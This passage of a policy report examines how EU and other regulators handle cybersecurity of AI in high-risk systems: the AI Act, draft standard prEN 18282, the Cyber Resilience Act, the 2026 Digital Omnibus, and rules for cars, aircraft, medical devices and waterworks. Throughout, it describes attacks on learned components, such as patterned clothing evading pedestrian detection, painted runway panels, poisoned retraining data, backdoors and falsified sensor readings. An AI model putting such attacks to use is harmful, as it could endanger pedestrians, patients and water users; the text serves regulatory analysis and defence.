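Under Article 25, a supplier whose model, data tool or component goes into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider on the information, technical access and help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An integrator can become the provider, for example by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then share its documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out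 such a change. A company could therefore sell a general vision model, forbid high-risk uses in the manual, and owe none of this information to an integrator who ignores the ban.

### How standards turn the law into engineering

The EU usually leaves the technical detail of product law to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk systems. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but they must then convince an assessor or a court that their method is as good. In practice, the standard will largely determine what "appropriate" means.

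CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is the draft cybersecurity standard. Under it, the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The chapter on measures takes the Act's five problems in turn and applies the same five verbs to each. The chapter on testing includes assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that call for a new test, red-team attacks and criteria for passing.

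The draft goes beyond the Act's list by defining direct and indirect prompt injection and including a part on generative models. Its definition of an adversarial example covers only a "small perturbation" of a normal input, so it excludes a boldly patterned jacket, but its definition of model evasion is broad enough to include one.

Two of the draft's principles limit what it can require. Under the draft, cybersecurity risks cannot all be eliminated, and there is no guarantee of protection against every attack. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility addresses the objection that fixed rules become outdated, since a provider needn't keep using a defence that attackers have beaten. But it also lets the provider decide, at least at first, what is attainable.

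*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. It also finds that the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements are poorly suited to agents, and that many agents are not high-risk. The agent that reads maintenance reports and sets the robot arm's speed would be high-risk if a mistake could injure someone.

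The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider could follow it fully and still protect the arm's controller with a weak password. It covers organisational measures, which the Act's paragraph on attacks omits, but its annex of recommended organisational controls is informative rather than binding.

The draft is also late. It went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, though the deadline for that stage was 27 August 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. The German comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards institute. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. Even after publication, the Commission must cite the standard before the legal presumption applies.

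The draft depends on companion standards. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in the same month. The quality management standard was further along, and its final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

Providers that don't want to wait can use a voluntary standard, ETSI EN 304 223. It is based on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025 and took to ETSI, the third European standards organisation, to make it international. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models, and include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, testing and monitoring. Unlike the AI Act, it calls for operators to run their own security tests, with the developer's help, before they put a system into service. ETSI did not write it under the Commission's request for AI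 Act standards, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15. It is still a reasonable place to start, because much of the work, such as listing every model and dataset, is the same for both.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as another way to comply

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Cars, medical devices and certified aviation products have their own rules. Its main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, protect products against unauthorised access, limit the ways attackers can get in, and provide security updates during a stated support period.

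A product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk AI system and its manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates would not be enough. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system meets Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

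This saves duplicate paperwork, but the Cyber Resilience Act was made for ordinary software. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes this applicable. Read literally, that could rule out almost any model that processes camera images, and the required updates can't fully fix the weakness. A recital in the AI Act, an introductory passage that explains the law's aims, states that the risk assessment should consider poisoning and adversarial attacks. How thoroughly manufacturers do so may again depend on standards.

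### The amendment of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

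The official reason for the postponement is that the standards and the national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The history of prEN 18282 supports this. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless the EU postpones the duties once more.

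A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the starting date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly, and for systems intended for public authorities it expires on 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage security work. If retraining a model against a new attack counts as a significant change, the provider would have to bring the whole system into line with the Act, whereas leaving the weakness alone would preserve the exemption. The Commission could reduce this problem by explaining when retraining counts.

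The amendment also clarified the definition of a safety component, which previously covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, optimisation or quality control don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The stated reason is that the old definition was unclear and might have made too many systems high-risk.

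The new definition changes less than it seems to, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, already interpreted the old one in much the same way. The main narrowing may concern property, since the exception for dangerous failures mentions only health and safety. An optimisation tool that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone may now fall outside the definition.

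### Why machinery moved, and why trade unions object

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a few administrative articles apply, and the technical requirements must come through the product law itself. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts (a kind of secondary legislation), which must apply by 2 August 2028.

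The official aim was to avoid overlaps between the two laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

In *Social Europe*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, and only the driver's reaction prevents an accident. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and attributes the change partly to lobbying by the machinery industry. It fears that the new requirements will be weaker and that machine makers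 will face no equivalent AI rules for two years.

The complaint about two years is only partly fair. The amendment delayed the requirements for all regulated products to August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then even if it had stayed in Section A. The move does add a risk after that date. In Section A, the requirements would have taken effect automatically, but now the Commission has to write them first in delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. If those acts are late, machinery will have no AI-specific security requirements.

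The confederation's argument that "standards are not law" is stronger. Under the amendment, machine makers may follow AI Act standards during the transition, and those who do are presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission has yet to add those requirements, so the presumption currently has no effect.

The definition is less of a problem for the forklift. A braking system designed to prevent collisions qualifies on both grounds, because it has a safety purpose and its failure would endanger people. The confederation is concerned that lawmakers might narrow the definition further.

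The amendment may remove the operator's specific duties to oversee and monitor the AI, a gap the confederation doesn't mention. It lists which parts of the AI Act the delegated acts must reflect: the technical requirements, including Article 15, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which sets out the operator's duties. General workplace safety law still binds a factory that uses the AI.

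In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets cybersecurity rules for machinery. Where appropriate to the risks, it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. This wording doesn't mention learned components, but it is broad enough to include the jacket. Published research makes it harder each year for a manufacturer to argue that an attack isn't reasonably foreseeable because nobody has yet carried it out on a real factory.

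### Three cases

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two ways a civilian system can become high-risk. In the first, the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). In the second, the system serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of both. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

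#### A camera that stops a robot arm

The robot cell is machinery, which EU product law regulates. The camera's purpose is to prevent injuries, so it has a safety function. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop.

Whether the camera needs an outside assessment is harder to settle. The Machinery Regulation lists products that need closer scrutiny, including devices that detect people and safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers of the detection devices may check their own products if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Self-evolving components always need an outside body, and lawyers could argue about whether a model that stops learning before delivery is self-evolving. The answer doesn't change the camera's classification,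 because the Commission's draft treats compulsory use of harmonised standards as equivalent to an outside check, but it matters for security because it decides whether anyone other than the manufacturer examines the camera before sale.

The camera is therefore high-risk, but Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Its provider must meet the Machinery Regulation's general security rules from January 2027 and the new AI requirements by August 2028.

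#### Software that protects a gas network

Suppose a model predicts dangerous pressure in a gas network and closes valves before a pipe bursts. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once, the first being that it is intended to be used as a safety component. The gas software meets this first condition because its purpose is to protect people and pipes.

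The provider could still try to use the exception for systems that pose no significant risk. The exception is meant for limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing an assessment. Software that closes valves by itself does much more, so it is high-risk.

Article 15 will apply directly to the software from 2 December 2027, and Article 26 will bind the gas company that runs it. If the company also develops the software, it is both provider and operator. Either way, the provider carries out the assessment before use without an outside body, because only biometric systems can require one among the uses in Annex III. If the software is also part of regulated pressure equipment, the provider follows the assessment procedure for that equipment instead.

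A model that only watches the gas network for hackers would be treated differently, because the AI Act does not count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, however, the Commission's draft would count such a component if its failure could endanger people. The exclusion leaves a weak point, since an attacker may start an attack on the valves by fooling the intrusion detector.

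#### A tool that optimises a machine's output

A model that adjusts a packing machine to fill more crates per hour also works inside regulated machinery, but its purpose is efficiency, so it has no safety function. The provider then has to consider what happens when the model fails. If the worst result is a slow shift or badly packed crates, the model is not a safety component and not high-risk.

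A model that can raise a machine's speed above the safe limit is a safety component, whatever purpose the manual states. The Commission's draft makes the same distinction for household heating. A model that optimises combustion in a gas boiler is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but a model that only plans heating times is not.

The draft requires the danger to be more than "a theoretical possibility". It counts external influences among the causes of failure, but its example is input in an unexpected format, not a deliberate attack. Suppose the tool has never chosen a dangerous speed in years of normal use, but an attacker could make it do so by altering its sensor readings. The provider might call that danger theoretical and treat the tool as low-risk. With a fixed speed limiter that the model can't override, the classification wouldn't depend on that judgment,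 because no failure of the tool, whether by accident or by attack, could make the machine run too fast.

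## What do the regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices require?

The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own product laws, and its security requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. All three sectors already have regulators who decide what a manufacturer must prove, but most of their rules were written for ordinary software. Three invented products serve as examples here: a car that brakes by itself when a camera model detects a pedestrian, an airliner that uses a camera model to find the runway during landing, and a hospital program that searches head scans for bleeding and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list.

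### Cars in Europe

In the EU, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity part of that approval. UNECE's forum on vehicle rules also includes countries such as Japan and China. The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Cybersecurity in the automotive industry* (2024), and to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

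The carmaker has to pass two checks, one of the company and one of the car. For the first, the company must have a "cyber security management system", a set of processes for finding, rating and treating risks from development until the last car of the type leaves the road. The authority's certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. For the second, the carmaker files a risk assessment, a description of its countermeasures, its test results and an account of how it handles risks from suppliers. The authority reads these documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated as high, so it may never test for the danger from patterned clothing if the carmaker rated that danger as low.

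An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. The annex doesn't mention machine learning, but several of the threats are relevant to it, including false satellite navigation signals, interference with sensors, compromised parts from suppliers, software altered before an update, and tampering with what a sensor measures (the annex's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor). The annex also lists abuse of access by the manufacturer's own staff, which the AI Act's wording about "unauthorised third parties" arguably leaves out.

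The countermeasures in the annex fit learned components less well. The car must verify that each message is authentic to guard against false ones, but a stop sign carries no digital signature. The annex prescribes security controls for systems with remote access to prevent interference with sensors, but these don't stop someone from aiming a laser at a sensor from the roadside. Comparing data from several sources would be more useful, but the annex lists it only as a remedy for falsified records such as mileage. However, the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, and find another countermeasure where the listed one is not enough.

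A carmaker could still argue that a patterned coat is outside the regulation, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components" and the coat doesn't touch any. This argument is weak, because the magnet in the earlier example also works by changing what a sensor picks up. But an authority that wants to require tests with patterned coats has to rely on the analogy with the magnet.

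To meet Regulation 155, carmakers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. This works reasonably well for evasion if engineers keep the rating current, because a hard attack can quickly become easy without any change to the car. Designing a pattern that fools a particular car may take an expert months, but once the expert publishes it, anyone with a printer can use it.

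ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It applies to a learned component's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring in service, and calls for a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough. It is mainly about failures without an attacker, such as a model missing cyclists at night because it was trained on too few pictures of them. A carmaker can therefore have its machine learning team follow ISO/PAS 8800 while a separate security team follows ISO/SAE 21434. Unless they work together, both teams may fail to test whether a patterned coat can cause errors in the camera's model.

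UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates and to protect each update against tampering on its way to the car. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any approved part of the vehicle and, if so, return to the approval authority. Emergency braking has its own UN approval with prescribed tests, so retraining the pedestrian model would normally count as affecting an approved part. A 2023 draft UN resolution on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation, also recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

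### Can the authorities judge a model?

An authority that can read a carmaker's risk assessment may still be unable to judge whether the carmaker's training process was sound. Britain and Germany raised this problem at the UN vehicle forum in March 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group* (2025), approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. The forum set up a working group, but a year later Sweden's representative said authorities still needed clarity on how to assess AI.

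The group's drafts address attacks more directly than Regulation 155 does. GlobalAutoRegs describes a catalogue from April 2026 with 23 risks, including data poisoning, and a draft reference document from May that adds lack of robustness as a risk. For each risk, the draft lists practices from existing standards. Britain proposed adding organisational risks, such as poor control of the AI supply chain. The document is meant as guidance, so an authority could use it to ask better questions but not to refuse approval.

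Regulation 155 also lets each country's approval authority choose its own methods and minimum levels, but the authority must share them with the others, which can object. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, published separate procedures for auditing the company and testing the vehicle. Because countries that apply the regulation generally recognise each other's approvals, a carmaker can choose where to apply. An authority with no expertise in machine learning could therefore approve a car for many countries.

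### The American alternative: certify yourself, recall later

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues binding safety standards, and carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet them. None of these standards covers cybersecurity, and NHTSA's advice on it is voluntary. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that there is no federal regulation of automated driving systems either.

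Writing a standard against evasion would be difficult because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as a braking distance is. A test with 50 published patterns would also meet that requirement, but manufacturers could train their models on those 50, and passing would then be little evidence that the models could handle any others.

The main protection comes after sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that the defect exists, notify owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate on its own and order a recall. A recall can happen before anyone is hurt. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely over its internet connection. Some recalls need only a software update. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars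 because their driver assistance software could, among other faults, enter junctions without stopping at the stop sign. Tesla corrected the software with an over-the-air update.

The Jeep had a specific flaw that engineers could fix. A patterned coat is a harder case because every known camera model can be fooled by something, and a manufacturer could argue that a weakness shared by the whole industry isn't a defect in its own product. NHTSA could reply that the law protects people against unreasonable risk, even if competitors pose the same risk. The outcome would probably depend on how easily the attack works on a moving car, and the road tests of stickers on commercial cars gave very uneven results.

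Self-certification lets useful systems reach the road sooner and avoids paying for reviews by officials who may not know what to look for. Recall works fairly well for accidental faults because crashes and complaints reveal them. An attack may make many cars fail at once without any such warning. European approval at least requires the manufacturer to record beforehand which attacks it considered, though the manufacturer may not have considered the right ones.

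### New rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, according to Sidley, but it does require the manufacturer to state the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road types and weather, and to have its safety management audited.

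The rules exist in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which countries with self-certification can also adopt. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write it into law, but that it may still influence regulators there. The other, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

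None of this fills the gap in Regulation 155's threat list. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, the new framework treats cybersecurity as a duty throughout a vehicle's life but stays consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The comparison with a competent driver could in principle cover evasion, because a human driver would brake for a pedestrian in a patterned coat. In practice, that depends on whether the authority asks for that scenario in the safety case.

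### Why aircraft software rules fit learned components badly

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US. Both accept the same software standard, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers break down what the aircraft must do into increasingly detailed requirements until programmers can turn each one into code. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must have a test. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every line and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

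The program for the simple camera model from the robot cell needs only a few lines of code, and a reviewer can trace each one to a requirement. Two pictures, one scoring above zero and one below, run every line and produce both outcomes, which fully meets the coverage target. But the model might miss half the workers, because a reviewer can't trace the values of its 10,000 weights to any requirement.

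EASA (2026) made the same point to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, noting that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its alternative is to collect evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished program. The manufacturer states the conditions in which the model may operate, shows that the data represent them, tests how well the model handles new and disturbed inputs, and monitors it in service. The evidence required grows with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. EASA would class the runway camera as assistance if it only highlights the runway for the pilots. If it steers the aircraft while the pilots supervise, it belongs to a higher level and needs more evidence.

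EASA has no binding AI rules yet. In its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that machine learning introduces. It published a proposed third issue of this guidance in June 2026. In November 2025, EASA also issued a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that it presents as its response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation. EASA's September overview doesn't mention that second proposal. Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for an aircraft with an unusual design, so a manufacturer must negotiate much of the evidence case by case.

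Industry is writing a companion standard, called ARP6983 by the American body SAE and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE. It describes how to develop and certify aviation products that contain machine learning, and is meant to do for models what DO-178C does for code. The first edition covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. It was still a draft in 2025, after six years of work.

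The July 2026 amendment to EU law also affected aviation, though much less than machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text, which adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the aviation regulation. The paragraph requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components under those articles. It is weaker than the machinery equivalent because it neither obliges the Commission to adopt those requirements nor sets a deadline. The paragraph is in force, but it binds only the Commission, so it gives the runway camera's manufacturer nothing new to do.

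EASA's overview says that learned systems may be sensitive to cyber threats, among other things, and suggests that authorities ask how data are protected and how operators would detect such threats. Existing certification rules for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". The industry standard behind that term excludes physical attacks. The rules clearly cover an intruder who alters the camera's data link, but they may not cover someone who lays a painted panel beside the runway.

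### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk. The manufacturer of the head-scan program would probably have to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar program already on the market. Devices in the highest risk class need full approval, based on their own clinical evidence.

Since 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required medical device manufacturers to address security in their applications to the FDA. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The application must include a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of all software components, commercial and open-source. The manufacturer must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. It must release updates to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities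 on a regular cycle, and to fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the required documents.

The security duty for medical devices is the firmest in the three sectors because Congress wrote it into the statute, but Congress had ordinary software in mind. A component list would show the FDA which image library a program uses, but it needn't include where the training scans came from or who had access to a pre-trained model before the manufacturer bought it.

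The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats that a manufacturer should address. Few documents that regulators in these sectors have issued to applicants are more explicit about attacks on learned components. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions during review.

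The FDA has also dealt with retraining more directly than the regulators of cars or aircraft. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Suppose the head-scan program finds 95 of the 100 bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The plan could allow retraining on newly discovered attacks provided that each new version still finds at least 94, which would limit the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

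Under such a plan, no outsider examines the data for each new version, and the fixed test could miss a backdoor. A good plan would therefore also specify who may add training data and how the manufacturer checks it.

In the EU, private certification companies called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to protect it against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention attacks on learned components. Article 15 of the AI Act does, so when it takes effect in August 2028, it will be a bigger change for medical devices than for cars or aircraft. In December 2025, however, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same part of the AI Act as cars and aircraft, which would leave the requirements to medical device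 law.

The AI Act has a rough counterpart to the FDA's plans. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for a system that keeps learning in service, changes don't count as substantial if the provider described them and had them assessed at the start.

### One attack in three systems

Suppose all three products have been on sale for a year when a university group publishes evasion attacks on them. A printed coat hides its wearer from the car, a painted panel makes the runway appear 20 metres to the left, and an invisible change to a head scan conceals a bleed. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the attacks.

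| Product | Who must act | How fast | Does retraining need new approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, EU | Manufacturer | Within a "reasonable timeframe" | Usually, because emergency braking is an approved system |
| Car, US | Manufacturer, if the weakness is a safety defect | Report to NHTSA in five working days, then notify owners and repair | No, but the car must still meet the safety standards |
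| Aircraft, EU | Manufacturer, then EASA and the airlines | Report within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition; EASA sets the deadline for airlines | Yes, if the change appreciably affects airworthiness |
| Device, US | Manufacturer | As soon as possible, if the risk is critical and uncontrolled | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |
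| Device, EU | Manufacturer | No fixed number of days without a serious incident | Yes, if the change is significant |

The deadlines are less strict than they look, because most of them start only when somebody, usually at the manufacturer, decides that the weakness is serious. The manufacturer has a reason to wait. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year, and more often "if relevant". A carmaker that thinks the coat doesn't matter outside the laboratory might not report it for eleven months. The authority can then demand a remedy, and can withdraw the company's certificate if the response is inadequate. The FDA's 2016 guidance on security after sale is more precise. It offers manufacturers relief from some reporting duties if they tell customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and fix it within 60.

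Sixty days may be enough to repair ordinary code, but retraining a model and checking it on every kind of patient could take longer, so at first it matters most what people can do without the model. An airline can switch the runway camera off and land with its usual instruments, and EASA can order this with an emergency airworthiness directive. The hospital can go back to reading scans in order of arrival, though this would delay some urgent cases. The carmaker has the worst options. Switching off emergency braking would endanger every pedestrian to protect against a coat that hardly anyone owns, so the carmaker will probably leave it on and start retraining.

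The retrained model then needs approval, and a strict approval process can weaken security. Suppose an authority takes three months to approve each retrained model, and researchers publish a new attack every two months. At least one published attack will then always work on the cars in use. Faster approval shortens this delay, but a rushed model may miss more pedestrians in ordinary coats. The American carmaker can release its retrained model immediately, but if the model is worse, its customers will find out while driving.

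A plan approved in advance is the best of these arrangements for a weakness that nobody can remove permanently, because the regulator examines the method once and the manufacturer can then repeat it. Car and aircraft regulators could do the same for retraining that doesn't change the system's purpose. They would also need to decide in advance how much ordinary performance a manufacturer may give up, because the manufacturer should not make that safety judgment alone.

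### What the National Academies found missing

In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that governments have made progress with guidance, but that guidance alone can't meet the strict needs of safety-critical systems. They concluded that new standards, regulations and test methods are necessary, and that general AI standards have to fit with those of each sector. They regard international work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions, as a foundation for several industries.

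The National Academies also compared when regulators get involved: the FAA usually takes part early in the development of a safety system, whereas NHTSA more often comes in near the end. The timing matters particularly for learned components, because an official who arrives late can test the finished model but can't do much about training data that the manufacturer collected two years before. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it enters broad use, instead of having regulators investigate after accidents. They add that existing rules on updates need to expand to cover continual changes to models.

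Their main proposal for testing resembles a driving test, in which a vehicle demonstrates set skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. No test track can cover enough situations, so they would add detailed simulations and use the track to check that the simulations are faithful. A committee of experts would keep changing the scenarios so that manufacturers can't design for the test. Changing the scenarios only partly protects against attackers, so the committee would also need people who deliberately search for patterns that defeat a particular model.

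The National Academies also consider it essential to learn from incidents. Companies would report crashes and near misses in which the system misread its surroundings, much as civil aviation already does. An independent body would analyse them, and manufacturers would have to upgrade the systems already in use. The proposal is aimed at accidents, but it would be especially useful for uncovering attacks, because a carmaker would have to report that its car failed to see a pedestrian even if nobody suspected an attack. Investigators who received ten such reports from the same street would have a reason to look for the cause.

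## What is asked of those who run power, water and industrial plants?

Carmakers and medical device makers sell many copies of one design, which regulators can examine. A waterworks or power station is usually a one-off installation with parts from many suppliers, so its operator has to make more of the security decisions. Governments have given operators detailed advice on using AI, but most of it is voluntary, and the binding rules contain little about learned components.

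### How a plant's computers are layered

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Engineers commonly arrange it in levels using the Purdue model. The levels and uses of AI in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The waterworks example does not come from that document.

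| Level | What it contains | At a waterworks | Use of learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Chlorine sensor and dosing pump | Readings from here train the models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process | The controller that sets the pump's speed | Small models that spot unusual readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
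| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of past readings | Models that forecast maintenance or recommend settings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning, purchasing and billing | Language models and agents, and models that detect intruders |

Predictive models typically work on levels 0 to 3 and language models on levels 4 and 5. CISA expects vendors to build more AI into plant equipment, and some of these devices already need an internet connection to function. The level matters for security because staff have days to notice a bad maintenance forecast, while a bad command to a pump takes effect at once.

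Suppose a town's waterworks treats 10 million litres of river water a day. It adds chlorine to kill germs. Other matter in the water uses up part of the chlorine, and the rest protects the water in the pipes:

chlorine left = dose − chlorine used up

A waterworks might use a model to set its chlorine dose. The model predicts how much chlorine the river water will use up, based on the water's temperature and cloudiness, and adjusts the dosing pump every five minutes. If the water uses up 1.5 milligrams per litre and the plant wants 0.8 left, the right dose is 2.3. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and far too much makes the water unsafe to drink. An attacker could push the dose either way by falsifying the cloudiness readings or by corrupting the archive the waterworks uses to retrain the model.

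### The four principles

CISA issued its principles on 3 December 2025 together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

CISA and its partners are firmest in saying that AI "such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information. The dosing model is a predictive model and produces no text, so it's unclear whether the warning covers it. A cautious waterworks would let the model choose a dose within safe limits and have something else enforce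 those limits. EU law is more permissive, since it allows a learned component to be a safety component if it meets the legal requirements.

Under the second principle, the operator first asks whether an established technology would do. At the waterworks, a conventional controller could measure the remaining chlorine and correct the dose, so the model is worth having only if it reacts to changes in the river enough sooner to be useful. The agencies illustrate this step with a fictional model that is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. They leave out the risk that the model misses a failing generator, which would interest a saboteur more.

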